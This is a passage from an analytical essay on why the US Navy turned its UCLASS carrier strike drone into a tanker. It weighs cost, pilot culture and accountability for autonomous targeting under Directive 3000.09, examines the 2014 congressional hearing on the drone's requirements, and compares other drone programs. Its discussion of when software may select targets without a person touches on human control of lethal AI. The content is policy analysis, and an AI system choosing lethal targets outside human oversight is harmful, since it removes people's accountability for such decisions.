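In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes taking responsibility for a mistake as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos authorized fire on what snipers, machine gunners and radio intercepts all indicated was the enemy, but the location was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that, as platoon leader, he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in close ground combat, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean. A carrier drone falls between these cases because it flies through uncluttered sky, but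 many of its targets would be vehicles on the ground near civilians.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not ban autonomous weapons. It defined them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An aircraft that flies itself, tracks vehicles and suggests which one to attack can therefore still count as semi-autonomous.

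A service that wanted an autonomous weapon outside a few exempt uses needed approval from the Pentagon's policy chief, its acquisition chief and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both before formal development and before giving the weapon to troops. The 2012 text also required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft be designed not to attack new targets by itself if communications failed. A Navy drone that hunted launchers while its communications were jammed would therefore have needed those officials' approval, while one that bombed preselected targets would not.

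CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the review "incredibly rigorous." It also noted that the directive never required a "human in the loop," a phrase that does not appear in the policy. Misreadings of the directive could have influenced UCLASS without leaving a trace in the program's documents. Officials who thought the Pentagon had banned autonomous attacks, or who dreaded the review, might never have proposed a drone that needed it.

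The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Its news service reported that the core was unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive*), and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision imposed no major new limits. The revision added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who also heads the JROC, replaced the Chairman as one of the reviewers. The revision removed the sentence about lost communications, but the definitions have much the same effect, because under them a drone that selects a new target when its link fails counts as an autonomous weapon.

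The table applies the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) to tasks a carrier drone might perform.

| Task | Who selects the target | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing a bridge chosen before takeoff | A person | No |
| Attacking a launcher that a person confirms over the data link | A person | No |
| Pursuing a particular tank formation after it scatters | A person at first, then perhaps software | Unclear |
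| Searching an area and attacking any launcher found there | Software | Yes, twice |
| Jamming radars without damaging them | Software | No |
| Refueling other aircraft, unarmed | Nobody | Outside the directive |

Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and aircraft, or unmanned vehicles are also exempt from the review, as long as they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether the process has ever stopped one.

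The directive requires every weapon it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. The phrase does not specify how recently a person must have looked at the target, how large an area the weapon may search or how much the commander must know about the weapon's software.

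The example of the scattered tanks in the table comes from the same article. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks disperse before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt them one by one and break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible. A drone looking for a launcher that had moved would raise the same problem, so the directive narrows Sparrow's gap but does not close it.

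In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed annually after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this gave the directive a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was due on September 3, and the 2023 rules apply until a new text replaces them. The accountability section of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes commanders answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but does not mention mistaken attacks. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss a memorandum that leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

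A draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 would go further. It would write the review into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. It would also require records of the data and logic behind the weapon's choice of targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Such records would help investigators establish whether a bad attack came from faulty software, poor testing or a careless order. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work, even though that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

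### Trust among troops and the public

Surveys from the UCLASS years found much more support for armed drones than for autonomous weapons. In May 2015, the Pew Research Center surveyed 2,002 American adults and found that 58 percent approved of drone missile strikes against extremists abroad, while 35 percent disapproved. Two years earlier, a survey of 1,000 Americans commissioned by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55 percent opposed weapons that choose their own targets and 26 percent favored them. The questions differed too much for an exact comparison, but Americans could evidently approve of human-controlled drones while opposing autonomous ones.

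Opposition was even higher among the active-duty troops in Carpenter's survey, at 73 percent. That group must have been small in a sample of 1,000, so the figure is only weak evidence that service members shared the public's doubts.

Accountability was a common reason for these doubts, though not the main one. Ipsos polled adults in 26 countries in December 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban. Sixty-one percent opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22 percent supported them. Among the opponents, 66 percent said letting machines kill would cross a moral line, and 54 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable. Respondents judged the idea in general, without a particular enemy or mission to consider.

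In two survey experiments with Americans, published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that support for developing autonomous weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. Both conditions would have applied to a carrier drone that spared pilots from modern air defenses, so public opinion probably would not have ruled it out.

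Troops who depend on air support can distrust a drone even when a person is flying it. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed and interviewed American soldiers and airmen who direct airstrikes from the ground. Most preferred crewed aircraft, especially when friendly troops were under fire. They wanted someone overhead who understood the danger and felt some of it. Their distrust could have made a strike drone less popular, but it was mostly about whether the help would be good enough, not who would take the blame for a mistake.

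### What the UCLASS record contains

The official explanations Gertler collected for the 2012 change are about money. GAO's reports and Work's later account of the tanker decision add the schedule and the need for stealth. None of them mentions responsibility for mistaken attacks.

The full requirements documents and the draft request to industry are not public, so they might cite accountability worries. But the public silence is stronger evidence against this explanation than against the pilot-culture one, because refusing to let a machine choose whom to kill is a respectable position that senior officials took openly. If that position had decided the fate of UCLASS, somebody would probably have said so.

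Nothing in the public record shows that UCLASS was supposed to choose its own targets. Secretary Mabus called the eventual aircraft "autonomous," but that could mean an aircraft that flies itself to a target a person has chosen, and the Navy called it only "semi-autonomous" in its budget papers. The X-45A software of 2005 decided which aircraft should attack, a smaller step than deciding what to attack.

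The 2011 requirement for a drone that could survive in highly contested airspace implies that the aircraft might lose contact with its operators. The Navy could have handled this by limiting the drone to preselected targets whenever the link failed. The drone would have been less useful against mobile launchers but could still have attacked airfields, bridges, fixed radars and command posts. Nobody has published evidence that the Navy considered this compromise and rejected it.

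Paul Scharre's career also makes it unlikely that Directive 3000.09 was meant to end such programs. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, and in 2015 he argued that the Navy should keep flying the X-47B, so he evidently saw no conflict between the directive and further work on combat drones.

The missions the Navy added to UCLASS are stronger evidence against the accountability explanation. Its 2014 draft request emphasized counterterrorism, which had not appeared in the earlier plans Gertler lists. Counterterrorism strikes often target individuals who live among civilians, and a mistake can become an international scandal. Officials who mainly wanted to avoid answering for a drone's errors would probably not have chosen this mission. They seem to have been comfortable with it as long as a person made the decision.

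### What the Reaper shows

The Air Force had years of experience with that arrangement. Crews on the ground fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed successor to the Predator, and people authorize its strikes. On August 29, 2021, a Reaper fired a missile at a car in Kabul that American forces believed was carrying explosives. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended it, then admitted it was a mistake.

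An Air Force inspector general found errors in how people had interpreted and shared information, but no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody. Human authorization therefore does not guarantee that anyone will be punished for a mistake, which weakens the contrast that Sparrow drew between a pilot and a machine. But human authorization did let investigators ask the people involved what they had seen and why they had believed it. If a drone had chosen the target itself, investigators would have had to rely on software records, and possibly on a learned model whose outputs its makers could not fully explain.

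The Reaper also shows that armed forces can tolerate serious accountability problems. The Air Force bought hundreds of Reapers and kept flying them through years of criticism over civilian deaths. Worries about those deaths led to rules on who could approve a strike and how certain they had to be, but did not lead the Air Force to move the Reaper to a support role such as refueling.

In most of the evidence about accountability, the worry limits what the software may decide, but the program continues. Anduril, an American defense company, sells a drone called the Altius that can find and track targets by itself. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still decides whether it attacks. The military still gets the aircraft, with a person answerable for each target. Even under a ban on autonomous target selection, the Navy could have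 built a stealthy drone that left attack decisions to an operator whenever it had a communications link.

Accountability worries could still have stopped UCLASS indirectly, by making an expensive aircraft harder to justify. Cruise missiles could already hit many fixed targets without risking a pilot, so a drone limited to preselected targets may have been worth much less to the Navy than one that could hunt launchers. In this version, officials rejected the drone because they knew nobody would let it hunt launchers, the one job missiles could not do, rather than on moral grounds. This is the most plausible way for accountability to have mattered, though no public document shows that anyone reasoned like this in 2012 or 2016.

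### What the explanation predicts

If accountability worries block armed drones altogether, the services should keep choosing unarmed aircraft even when armed ones are affordable and reliable and a person controls every attack. If the worries only limit the software, armed drones should return with people choosing their targets, while the Pentagon holds back those that choose targets on their own. Jamming should become autonomous before bombing, because it is exempt from the senior review and a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

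The technology explanation also predicts that deep, independent strikes will come last, but the two explanations should predict different outcomes once the software works. If officials still refuse to let a drone choose targets after tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than people do, accountability is the likelier obstacle. If they allow it soon after the tests succeed, the earlier delay was probably technical.

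Changes in political leadership also test this explanation. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, an American AI company, after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Leaders who would do this are unlikely to share the caution that Work expressed ten years earlier. If accountability worries held back the carrier strike drone, the Navy should now find it easier to win approval for one, and not seeking approval would mean that something else is holding the drone back.

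## Were the requirements balanced or watered down?

Cost and technology are enough to explain why the Navy gave up the strike drone if its analysis showed that a long-endurance surveillance drone was the best aircraft it could get. If officials had decided before the analysts finished, something else may have shaped the program. The two sides argued about this publicly on July 16, 2014, before the House Armed Services Committee's seapower subcommittee.

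Randy Forbes, the subcommittee's chairman, thought the Navy's draft requirements overemphasized endurance. Three of his first four witnesses agreed: Robert Martinage, a former deputy undersecretary of the Navy; Shawn Brimley, who had worked on defense policy in the Obama administration; and Bryan McGrath, a former destroyer captain who had helped lead Navy policy for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. The fourth, Ronald O'Rourke of the Congressional Research Service, took no side. Three officials then defended the requirements: Vice Admiral Paul Grosklags of the Navy's acquisition staff, Mark Andress of the information directorate that sponsored the drone, and Brigadier General Joseph Guastella of the Joint Staff, who helped run the JROC's reviews.

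Neither side could show all its evidence, because the Navy had classified both the draft request to industry and much of the analysis behind it. Brimley had not read the request. Martinage had reviewed earlier drafts while working in the Navy Department but had not seen the latest one. McGrath (2014) admitted in *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS)* that outsiders could not be certain what the Navy was planning. But the officials confirmed the two numbers the critics objected to most, an unrefueled endurance of 14 hours and an internal weapons load of 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms).

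### Endurance, payload and stealth

A carrier aircraft's size is limited because it has to withstand catapult launches and carrier landings, fit the landing area and leave deck space for other aircraft. Martinage described the design as a triangle with unrefueled endurance, payload and survivability at its corners. Within the size limit, improving one of these reduces the other two.

Fuel for a longer flight uses weight and space that could have gone to weapons. Long flights also favor slender wings and a fuel-efficient engine, which usually needs a large flow of air. For stealth, designers want a smooth shape with few edges facing in different directions. They also want to bury the engine behind a curved duct, because radar reflects strongly from its spinning blades. The duct takes up room and wastes some of the engine's power.

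O'Rourke preferred a square, with cost as the fourth corner. More money might pay for a better engine or lighter materials, so officials who fix the budget first may rule out designs before anyone has seriously considered them.

### Why the Navy wanted 14 hours

The 14-hour endurance figure came from the carrier's flight schedule. Martinage (2014) explained in *Statement Before the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Seapower and Projection Forces* that a carrier normally launches and lands aircraft for 12 hours and then closes its deck overnight. The Navy wanted its two surveillance orbits to continue through the night, so a drone that took off just before the deck closed would have to stay up for about 12 hours before it could land. An endurance of 14 hours left a small margin.

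Martinage thought the Navy could solve this problem more cheaply. It could keep the deck open three or four hours longer, park the aircraft to leave room for one or two night landings, or refuel the drone from a land-based tanker. Keeping the deck open longer would shorten the closed period to eight or nine hours. A ten-hour drone could cover that, but an eight-hour drone would at best just match it.

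He also doubted that the Navy needed another surveillance aircraft, because it already planned to buy 68 Tritons, large land-based drones that can fly for more than 30 hours. He calculated that three of them could watch over a carrier group continuously. Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, could fly from destroyers and other ships. Grosklags replied that the Navy had studied both and decided that neither could support a carrier in real time wherever it went.

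McGrath understood why a commander would want a surveillance drone under his own control, since he would otherwise have to ask someone else for a Triton. But carrier groups already depended on Air Force tankers for much of their fuel in a long campaign, and McGrath saw no reason why they couldn't rely on outside aircraft for surveillance too. The Navy's preference was reasonable, but each surveillance drone would take up deck space that a strike aircraft could use.

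### Martinage's alternative

Martinage wanted a drone that could take off from a carrier, find and hit a defended target at least 1,000 miles away, and avoid being shot down. Once a design met those conditions, he wanted it to carry as many weapons as would fit.

| Feature | Navy's initial requirement | Martinage's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unrefueled endurance | About 14 hours | 8 to 10 hours |
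| Internal weapons load | 1,000 pounds (450 kg) | 3,000 to 4,000 pounds (1,400 to 1,800 kg) |
| Main weapons | 500-pound guided bombs or smaller ones | Bombs, plus missiles launched from a distance |
| Refueling in flight | Fittings at first, a working system later | A working system from the start, for missions of 24 to 48 hours |
| Stealth | Classified, with room for improvement | From every side, against the air defenses of 2025 to 2035 |

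A load of 1,000 pounds means two 500-pound bombs or four small-diameter bombs. Martinage said four small bombs would never overwhelm the defenses of a modern Chinese destroyer and disable it. Guastella answered in writing that the load was sufficient for the targets the Navy had studied, and that a new version of the small bomb could hit moving ships and vehicles from a distance. The target list was secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included such a destroyer.

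Endurance is easier to check. Martinage did not state a cruise speed, but his figures imply 400 to 425 knots. A drone's combat radius is half its endurance multiplied by its speed. At 400 knots (740 kilometers per hour), flying to a target 1,000 nautical miles (1,850 kilometers) away and back takes five hours, and the drone can spend the rest of its time over the target. The results below assume no wind and no fuel reserve.

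| Unrefueled endurance | Combat radius | Time over a target 1,000 nautical miles away |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,600 nautical miles (2,960 km) | 3 hours |
| 10 hours | 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 km) | 5 hours |
| 14 hours | 2,800 nautical miles (5,190 km) | 9 hours |

These results agree with Martinage's claim that his drone could spend three to four hours over such a target and return with fuel left. Its radius would be about three times that of the Navy's fighters.

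The last row may overstate the performance of the Navy's drone, because an aircraft built for endurance often flies more slowly. The Navy required it to attack a target 2,000 nautical miles away and return. If that trip took all 14 hours, the average speed would be about 285 knots (530 kilometers per hour). At that speed the drone would reach no farther than Martinage's ten-hour design, and it would have seven hours over the nearer target instead of nine. The Navy set 2,000 nautical miles as a minimum, so the aircraft might have done better. Still, ten hours was already enough to reach distant targets, and the longer endurance was mainly useful for watching an area.

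Refueling would have increased the advantage of Martinage's design in a war with China. He estimated that Chinese fighters and their missiles would keep American tankers 750 to 1,000 nautical miles away. Unlike American fighters, his drone could fly from there to its targets and back to the tanker.

Joe Courtney, a Democrat on the subcommittee, pointed out that this plan relied on refueling an unmanned aircraft in flight, which tankers were not yet doing. Martinage answered that crewed aircraft standing in for drones had already tested the technique, and the X-47B refueled in flight nine months later. O'Rourke made the more lasting objection that a drone that needs fuel from a carrier's own aircraft reduces the range of the rest of the air wing, and that the Navy had to account for this.

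### The Navy's cost argument

Andress said the Navy had compared drones with endurances of 8, 10, 12, 14 and 24 hours. It rejected the 24-hour drone, the most economical option, because it would have been too hard to operate from a carrier, mostly because of its wingspan. The eight-hour drone had by far the highest life-cycle cost, which covers development, purchase and decades of operation. Andress said this cost was more than four times that of the 14-hour drone, and blamed fuel, the burden on tankers and the work of adapting drone and tanker to each other.

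The Navy did not publish the calculation, but simple arithmetic shows how the gap could be so large. At 400 knots, an eight-hour drone can spend five hours in an orbit 600 nautical miles from the ship, while a 14-hour drone can spend 11. Continuous coverage would take about five flights a day with the eight-hour drone and just over two with the 14-hour drone. The Navy also wanted the option of a single orbit at 1,200 nautical miles (2,220 kilometers). At that distance, the eight-hour drone would have two hours on station and need 12 flights a day, while the 14-hour drone would have eight hours and need three. A ten-hour drone, which Martinage would also have accepted, would need six.

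For a strike mission, the Navy would need four drones carrying 1,000 pounds each to drop 4,000 pounds of bombs, but only one drone with Martinage's maximum load. A four-to-one cost ratio for surveillance is therefore weak evidence of which drone would be cheaper in an attack.

The Navy also found less benefit from the extra hours than the officials' testimony suggested. In a written answer after the hearing, O'Rourke said the Navy had studied four tactical situations and told him that an eight-hour drone was about as effective as a 14-hour one in three of them and somewhat less effective in the fourth. So the Navy chose 14 hours mainly to save money, and a shorter-range drone could have done most of the same work. O'Rourke had also heard from the four competing companies, and thought some of them might say the Navy had picked the wrong situations.

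O'Rourke found a similar problem in the affordability test. The Navy told him it had based its cost limit on the updated analysis, companies' estimates for the drone as then defined, and lessons from the X-47B. That could make the limit realistic, but he called the reasoning partly circular because it amounted to saying that "what is affordable is the program with the current requirements." Officials could then use affordability to discourage debate about those requirements. The cap on the cost of each surveillance orbit also favored long endurance. Grosklags wrote that the request would give companies an incentive to offer better survivability and room for more weapons too, but every design had to stay under the cap.

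Forbes also challenged the Navy's use of the word "affordability" by asking Grosklags whether an aircraft carrier or a Littoral Combat Ship was more affordable. Grosklags agreed that it depended on the mission. The Navy's budget was still limited, and Guastella reminded the subcommittee that the Pentagon faced about a trillion dollars in cuts over ten years. But a cost limit based on a surveillance design is poor evidence that the Navy could not have afforded a strike design.

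The critics disagreed about what a strike design would cost. Martinage argued that stealth adds little to the price, because it comes mostly from the aircraft's shape and price tends to depend on weight. McGrath accepted that a stealthy, autonomous strike drone would be more expensive and harder to build. Brimley said he would pay 20 to 35 percent more for one, though he offered that range only as a supposition. GAO concluded in 2015 that requirements centered on strike could be more demanding and costly. Martinage's view is the least convincing, since no carrier drone had yet combined all the features he wanted.

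### Could the Navy add stealth later?

The officials answered the critics mainly by saying that the aircraft could gain capabilities over time. The Navy sets a "threshold" that a new weapon must meet on delivery and an "objective" that it hopes to reach later. For UCLASS, the threshold covered surveillance and light strike in undefended airspace, and the objective included operations in contested airspace. Andress said the aircraft had to be able to support high-end operations in the 2020s and beyond.

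Martinage agreed the Navy could add features over time, such as radar-absorbing coatings, treated edges, sensors and new weapons. But he insisted it could not change the basic shape or the path air takes through the engine without building a new aircraft. Without a breakthrough in engines, he said, designers would have to give up some stealth and payload for a drone small enough for a carrier to fly for 14 hours. McGrath also thought a surveillance design could never evolve into one for defended airspace.

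Grosklags said the Navy had considered shape and engine layout, and that the companies had shown it designs that could become harder to detect without major changes to the airframe. He later wrote that a 14-hour drone with "a high degree of low observability" was possible. Both sides therefore accepted that the aircraft needed a stealthy shape from the start, but they disagreed about whether a 14-hour drone could have one.

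The hearing could not settle this because the companies' designs were secret. Grosklags dismissed the critics' preferred aircraft as technically unachievable, but he described an aircraft that "could not be seen by anybody." Martinage had asked for enough stealth to attack a target and survive, which is a lower standard.

The officials were less sure about payload. Andress said the drone could carry far more than 1,000 pounds and still fly for 14 hours. Grosklags corrected him, saying this would depend on the companies' proposals and the Navy would not require 14 hours with a heavier load. The drone would also have two attachment points under its wings or body, each able to hold 3,000 pounds (1,400 kilograms) of weapons or fuel. But weapons carried outside the aircraft reflect radar and add drag, so they would reduce both stealth and endurance.

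When Forbes asked whether the coming request would produce an aircraft that met the objective requirements, Andress said it was not designed to. The Navy planned to encourage companies to leave room for growth, an approach Martinage called "mostly smoke and mirrors." GAO's 2015 warning about redesign also suggests that growth would have been harder than the officials implied. In CSBA's *CBARS Drone Under OSD Review; Can A Tanker Become A Bomber?* (2016), Martinage applied the same reasoning to the tanker. He accepted that it could in theory evolve into a stealthy strike aircraft, but only if the Navy gave it the right shape and engine layout from the start, which would make it a less efficient tanker.

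### What the analysts had to decide

Guastella gave the House Armed Services Committee a list of the JROC's reviews that helps to show how the requirements changed. In June 2011, when the council approved the original strike and surveillance drone, it told the Navy to look for compromises that would keep it affordable and deliver it quickly. It put cost and schedule first as early as June 8, 2012. The Pentagon's cost assessment office certified the Navy's analysis that October, and in December the council set the requirement for surveillance orbits. (Gertler dates both of the 2012 memoranda to December, but Guastella's dates are more specific.)

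This order of events supports the budget explanation. The council wanted a cheap aircraft soon, and the analysts looked for a design that met those terms. But a tight budget alone did not require the Navy to favor endurance so heavily in the design. Someone also had to decide that continuous surveillance mattered more than a larger bomb load or better stealth.

Some of that demand came from the commands responsible for Africa, the Middle East and special operations, which had jointly submitted an urgent request for sea-based surveillance. The JROC declined to validate such a request in June 2012. Two years later, Grosklags still cited the commands' request as support for the drone's surveillance mission. The commands' interest helps explain why counterterrorism became so prominent in the requirements.

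Guastella defended the choice by arguing that the JROC had to consider all the armed forces' aircraft together. If a target was too far away or too well defended for UCLASS, another aircraft or weapon could attack it. That is a sensible way to avoid buying the same ability twice. Forbes replied that the armed forces also had many other ways to do surveillance, so the same argument could equally justify a strike drone.

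O'Rourke wondered whether the analysis was out of date. The Navy had done most of it between 2009 and 2011 and last updated it in April 2013. Since then, China had declared an air defense zone over the East China Sea and Russia had annexed Crimea. Guastella said the council had reviewed the requirements six times in three years, most recently in February 2014, before the annexation.

The requirements were a reasonable balance for an affordable surveillance drone but would have badly compromised a strike drone. Cost and technical limits explain why the Navy could not have long endurance, a heavy payload and strong stealth in one aircraft, but they explain less well why it put endurance first.

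In a written answer, Martinage said that some people in the Pentagon had been willing to weaken the drone so that naval aviators would resist it less and the Navy could get something onto the carrier. He had worked there, so his account is more credible than an outsider's guess, but he named nobody and had been on the losing side. McGrath opposed the same requirements but thought the simple explanation was resources.

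Martinage also criticized the Navy for thinking in terms of four to six drones per carrier. He wanted one or two squadrons, which would have replaced some of the crewed aircraft. A handful of surveillance drones would have cost less and threatened few pilots' jobs, so the requirements alone cannot show whether the people who wrote them cared more about cost or about jobs.

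## What other programs show

Other programs can help separate the effect of cost from that of pilots' interests, because the people who ran them had different budgets, enemies and career concerns. Several armed forces tested a combat drone and then bought something more modest. In a few cases, though, a surveillance drone gained missiles or a strike drone went into service. A good explanation of the Navy's tanker should account for both outcomes.

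### The armed Firebees

The Firebee began as a jet-powered target drone for gunners and pilots to practice on. The Air Force flew reconnaissance versions over Vietnam. The manufacturer, Ryan Aeronautical, had been proposing armed versions since 1953. According to AIN's *Armed UAVs have track record* (2006), the company dropped 250-pound (110-kilogram) bombs and cluster bombs from a Firebee in 1964. In the early 1970s it fired guided weapons from a version called the BGM-34, including Shrike missiles, which home on radar transmitters. The BGM-34 was meant to attack air defenses, the job the Air Force later wanted its X-45 to do.

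Lewis (2026) explains in *Firebee*, a video for the Air Force Research Laboratory, that the developers hoped to turn the BGM-34 into a modular aircraft for reconnaissance, strike or electronic warfare. Grant writes that a later model demonstrated all three roles between 1974 and 1977. By 1979, however, the Air Force had put all its air-launched, reusable drones into storage.

As budgets shrank, the Air Force kept its radar-homing missiles, cruise missiles and crewed strike aircraft. The missiles had no pilots aboard, so loyalty to piloted aircraft cannot fully explain this choice. Missiles also had a practical advantage over the Firebee because crews did not have to recover them and prepare them for another flight.

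Arms control may have mattered too. Grant attributes the scarcity of armed drones after 1945 chiefly to treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose negotiators did not clearly distinguish the drones from nuclear-capable cruise missiles. Treaties can explain only the later part of that period, since the two countries first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972. But in December 2000 Pentagon reviewers were still checking whether the X-45 would violate arms treaties, and they concluded that it would not.

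Forty years before the Navy gave up on UCLASS, the Firebee tests showed that a reusable drone could hit targets with guided weapons. People steered the Firebees by remote control, so the tests did not show that a drone could attack on its own. The case therefore supports the money explanation more clearly than the technology one. Worries about accountability do not appear in these accounts.

### Why the Air Force left the joint program

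The Air Force's exit from J-UCAS in 2006 is the closest comparison, because the Air Force and Navy were then developing similar aircraft with the same partners. Boeing's X-45A had completed 63 test flights by August 2005. It had dropped an unarmed guided bomb, flown in formation with a second X-45A, and passed from one control link to another by satellite. Boeing had also finished designing the larger X-45C, which would have carried 4,500 pounds (2,000 kilograms) of weapons.

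The Pentagon ended the joint program six months later. The U.S. Air Force budget document *Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS)* (2006) shows $1,830.5 million moving to the Navy's program over five years.

| Fiscal year | Navy program after the transfer ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 239.0 |
| 2008 | 310.0 |
| 2009 | 369.4 |
| 2010 | 491.1 |
| 2011 | 421.0 |
| Total | 1,830.5 |

The Pentagon had planned to spend $400.1 million on the joint program in 2007 alone, so it saved some money in the first year. But saving money can't have been its only aim, because it passed $1.8 billion on to a similar aircraft. The official reason was that the joint demonstration "does not directly deliver a combat capability," but that was equally true of the Navy's demonstration, which the Pentagon kept. A better clue is the document's statement that the Air Force would concentrate on a new way to strike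 at long range.

By then the Air Force and the Navy wanted different aircraft. Axe (2006), in *Who Killed the Killer Drone*, cites an analysis by the defense publisher Jane's that found the X-45's small weapons load did not match the range and endurance the Air Force wanted. The Air Force had enlarged its version several times and would probably have enlarged it again, but a carrier aircraft could not keep growing. A Navy captain told Axe that the Navy wanted a smaller aircraft, first for reconnaissance in defended airspace and later to support troops on the ground.

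General John Jumper, the Air Force's chief of staff until September 2005, supported the X-45 early on but later questioned its purpose. According to Grant, Jumper did not think it could win a dogfight, and he wanted the mission to determine the aircraft's size and shape. Program managers also admitted that their hardest problem was getting the drones to communicate with one another and with crewed aircraft.

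Axe's sources offered a less flattering explanation. One of them, who had evidently worked on the X-45, said Air Force officials had admitted off the record that the drone was "simply too good in key areas." The officials supposedly feared that a successful test would make it harder to keep Congress committed to the Joint Strike Fighter, later called the F-35.

The source compared how the X-45C and the F-35 would attack a missile site with a small guided bomb. The bomb has the same maximum range whichever aircraft drops it, so both would have to come about equally close to the site. The X-45C had a smaller and smoother shape, which should have made it harder to detect, and nobody would die if the enemy shot it down. This argument about survival is sensible, but it assumes that the drone could find the site and stay in contact with its controllers. Unlike the X-45C, the F-35 was also supposed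 to fight other aircraft.

The allegation is hard to check, and its two published versions are easy to mistake for independent accounts. Spataro and colleagues repeated it in 2022 and attributed it to a Boeing employee, but their quotation matches Axe's almost word for word. Both quotations probably come from the same person, who was repeating what unnamed officials had said and whose company had just lost the program.

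Better evidence points to a milder preference for crewed aircraft. Grant notes that the Air Force said very little about drones in its 2004 statement to Congress and presented the F-22 and F-35 as its central weapons. Senior Boeing representatives also complained of resistance from the people who would operate the X-45.

The bomber plan does not fit neatly with that preference. On paper, the Air Force was leaving a medium-sized drone for a future long-range strike force that would be about 45 percent unmanned, a goal set in the Pentagon's 2006 review. But the Pentagon canceled the first version of the bomber in 2009, and its successor, the B-21, first flew in November 2023 with a crew aboard. A planner in 2006 could have sincerely expected a different result, but the outcome is what the culture explanation would predict.

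Grant considers it plausible that the Air Force left the public program to continue the drone in a classified one, and points to the service's later stealthy surveillance drones, the RQ-170 and RQ-180. The simplest explanation for the public record is that the two services disagreed about what they needed. Money and pilots' preferences then affected which aircraft each service was willing to argue for.

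### Britain and France

Britain came closest to repeating the Navy's experience. BAE Systems built a stealthy, tailless jet called Taranis to show the Ministry of Defence that British industry could make a long-range strike drone. It cost about £185 million and first flew in August 2013, a month after the X-47B landed on a carrier. Like the X-47B, Taranis was a test aircraft that was not meant for combat.

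Britain and France planned to build a successor together. In March 2016, a few weeks after the Pentagon announced its tanker, they agreed to prepare for prototypes costing more than £1.5 billion, but they never built the prototypes. In 2017 France chose Germany as its partner for a new generation of combat aircraft, and in 2018 Britain announced Tempest, a fighter that would initially have a pilot.

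The Royal Air Force then worked on Mosquito, a cheaper drone to accompany its fighters, but canceled it in June 2022 before it had flown. Officials said smaller and less expensive drones would be better value. In May 2025 the service introduced StormShroud, a small propeller-driven aircraft that jams enemy radars to protect Typhoon and F-35 fighters. Britain had moved from a stealthy strike aircraft to a support drone in twelve years.

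Cost explains much of this. Britain has a far smaller defense budget than the United States and could hardly develop a stealthy drone and a new fighter at once without partners. Pilots would also have wanted Britain to fund the fighter, but there were other reasons to do so, because Britain needed to replace its Typhoons eventually and had many jobs in its fighter industry to protect. Accountability is a weak explanation, because the Royal Air Force had been firing missiles from remotely piloted Reapers since 2008, and BAE Systems had said that a person would control any attack by an aircraft based on Taranis.

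France started similarly but followed a different course. Dassault, which makes the Rafale fighter, led six European countries in building nEUROn, a stealthy test drone with a budget of about €400 million. It first flew in December 2012, and in 2015 it dropped a guided bomb from an internal bay at a range in Sweden. That took it a step closer to combat than the X-47B, which never released a weapon. France then had no plan for an operational version for almost a decade.

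In October 2024 the French government announced a stealthy combat drone that would fly with an upgraded Rafale from about 2033. Dassault said the drone would build on the nEUROn test aircraft, carry its weapons internally and keep a person involved in decisions. If the schedule holds, the drone will enter service about 21 years after nEUROn's first flight.

The French plan delays the combat drone but does not change it to a support role, because the drone is supposed to carry weapons into defended airspace. It will still depend on a Rafale, which suits pilots, engineers who want a short data link, and Dassault, which will sell both aircraft. The plan is therefore consistent with the culture explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

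Both European countries stopped after their test flights, although neither had the US Navy's particular divisions between aviators, surface officers and submariners. This suggests that a program can stop at that stage without the Navy's internal politics. The shared obstacles were the cost of turning a demonstrator into a weapon, untested combat tasks, and a crewed fighter program competing for the same engineers and money.

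### How the Predator gained missiles

The Predator changed in the opposite direction, from surveillance to strike, in about sixteen months. It weighed less than a small car, had a four-cylinder engine, and cruised at only 80 knots (150 kilometers per hour). General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, wanted it in the mid-1990s because the service was retiring its last reconnaissance jets. Its cameras were useful over Bosnia, but it had no weapons to attack the targets they found.

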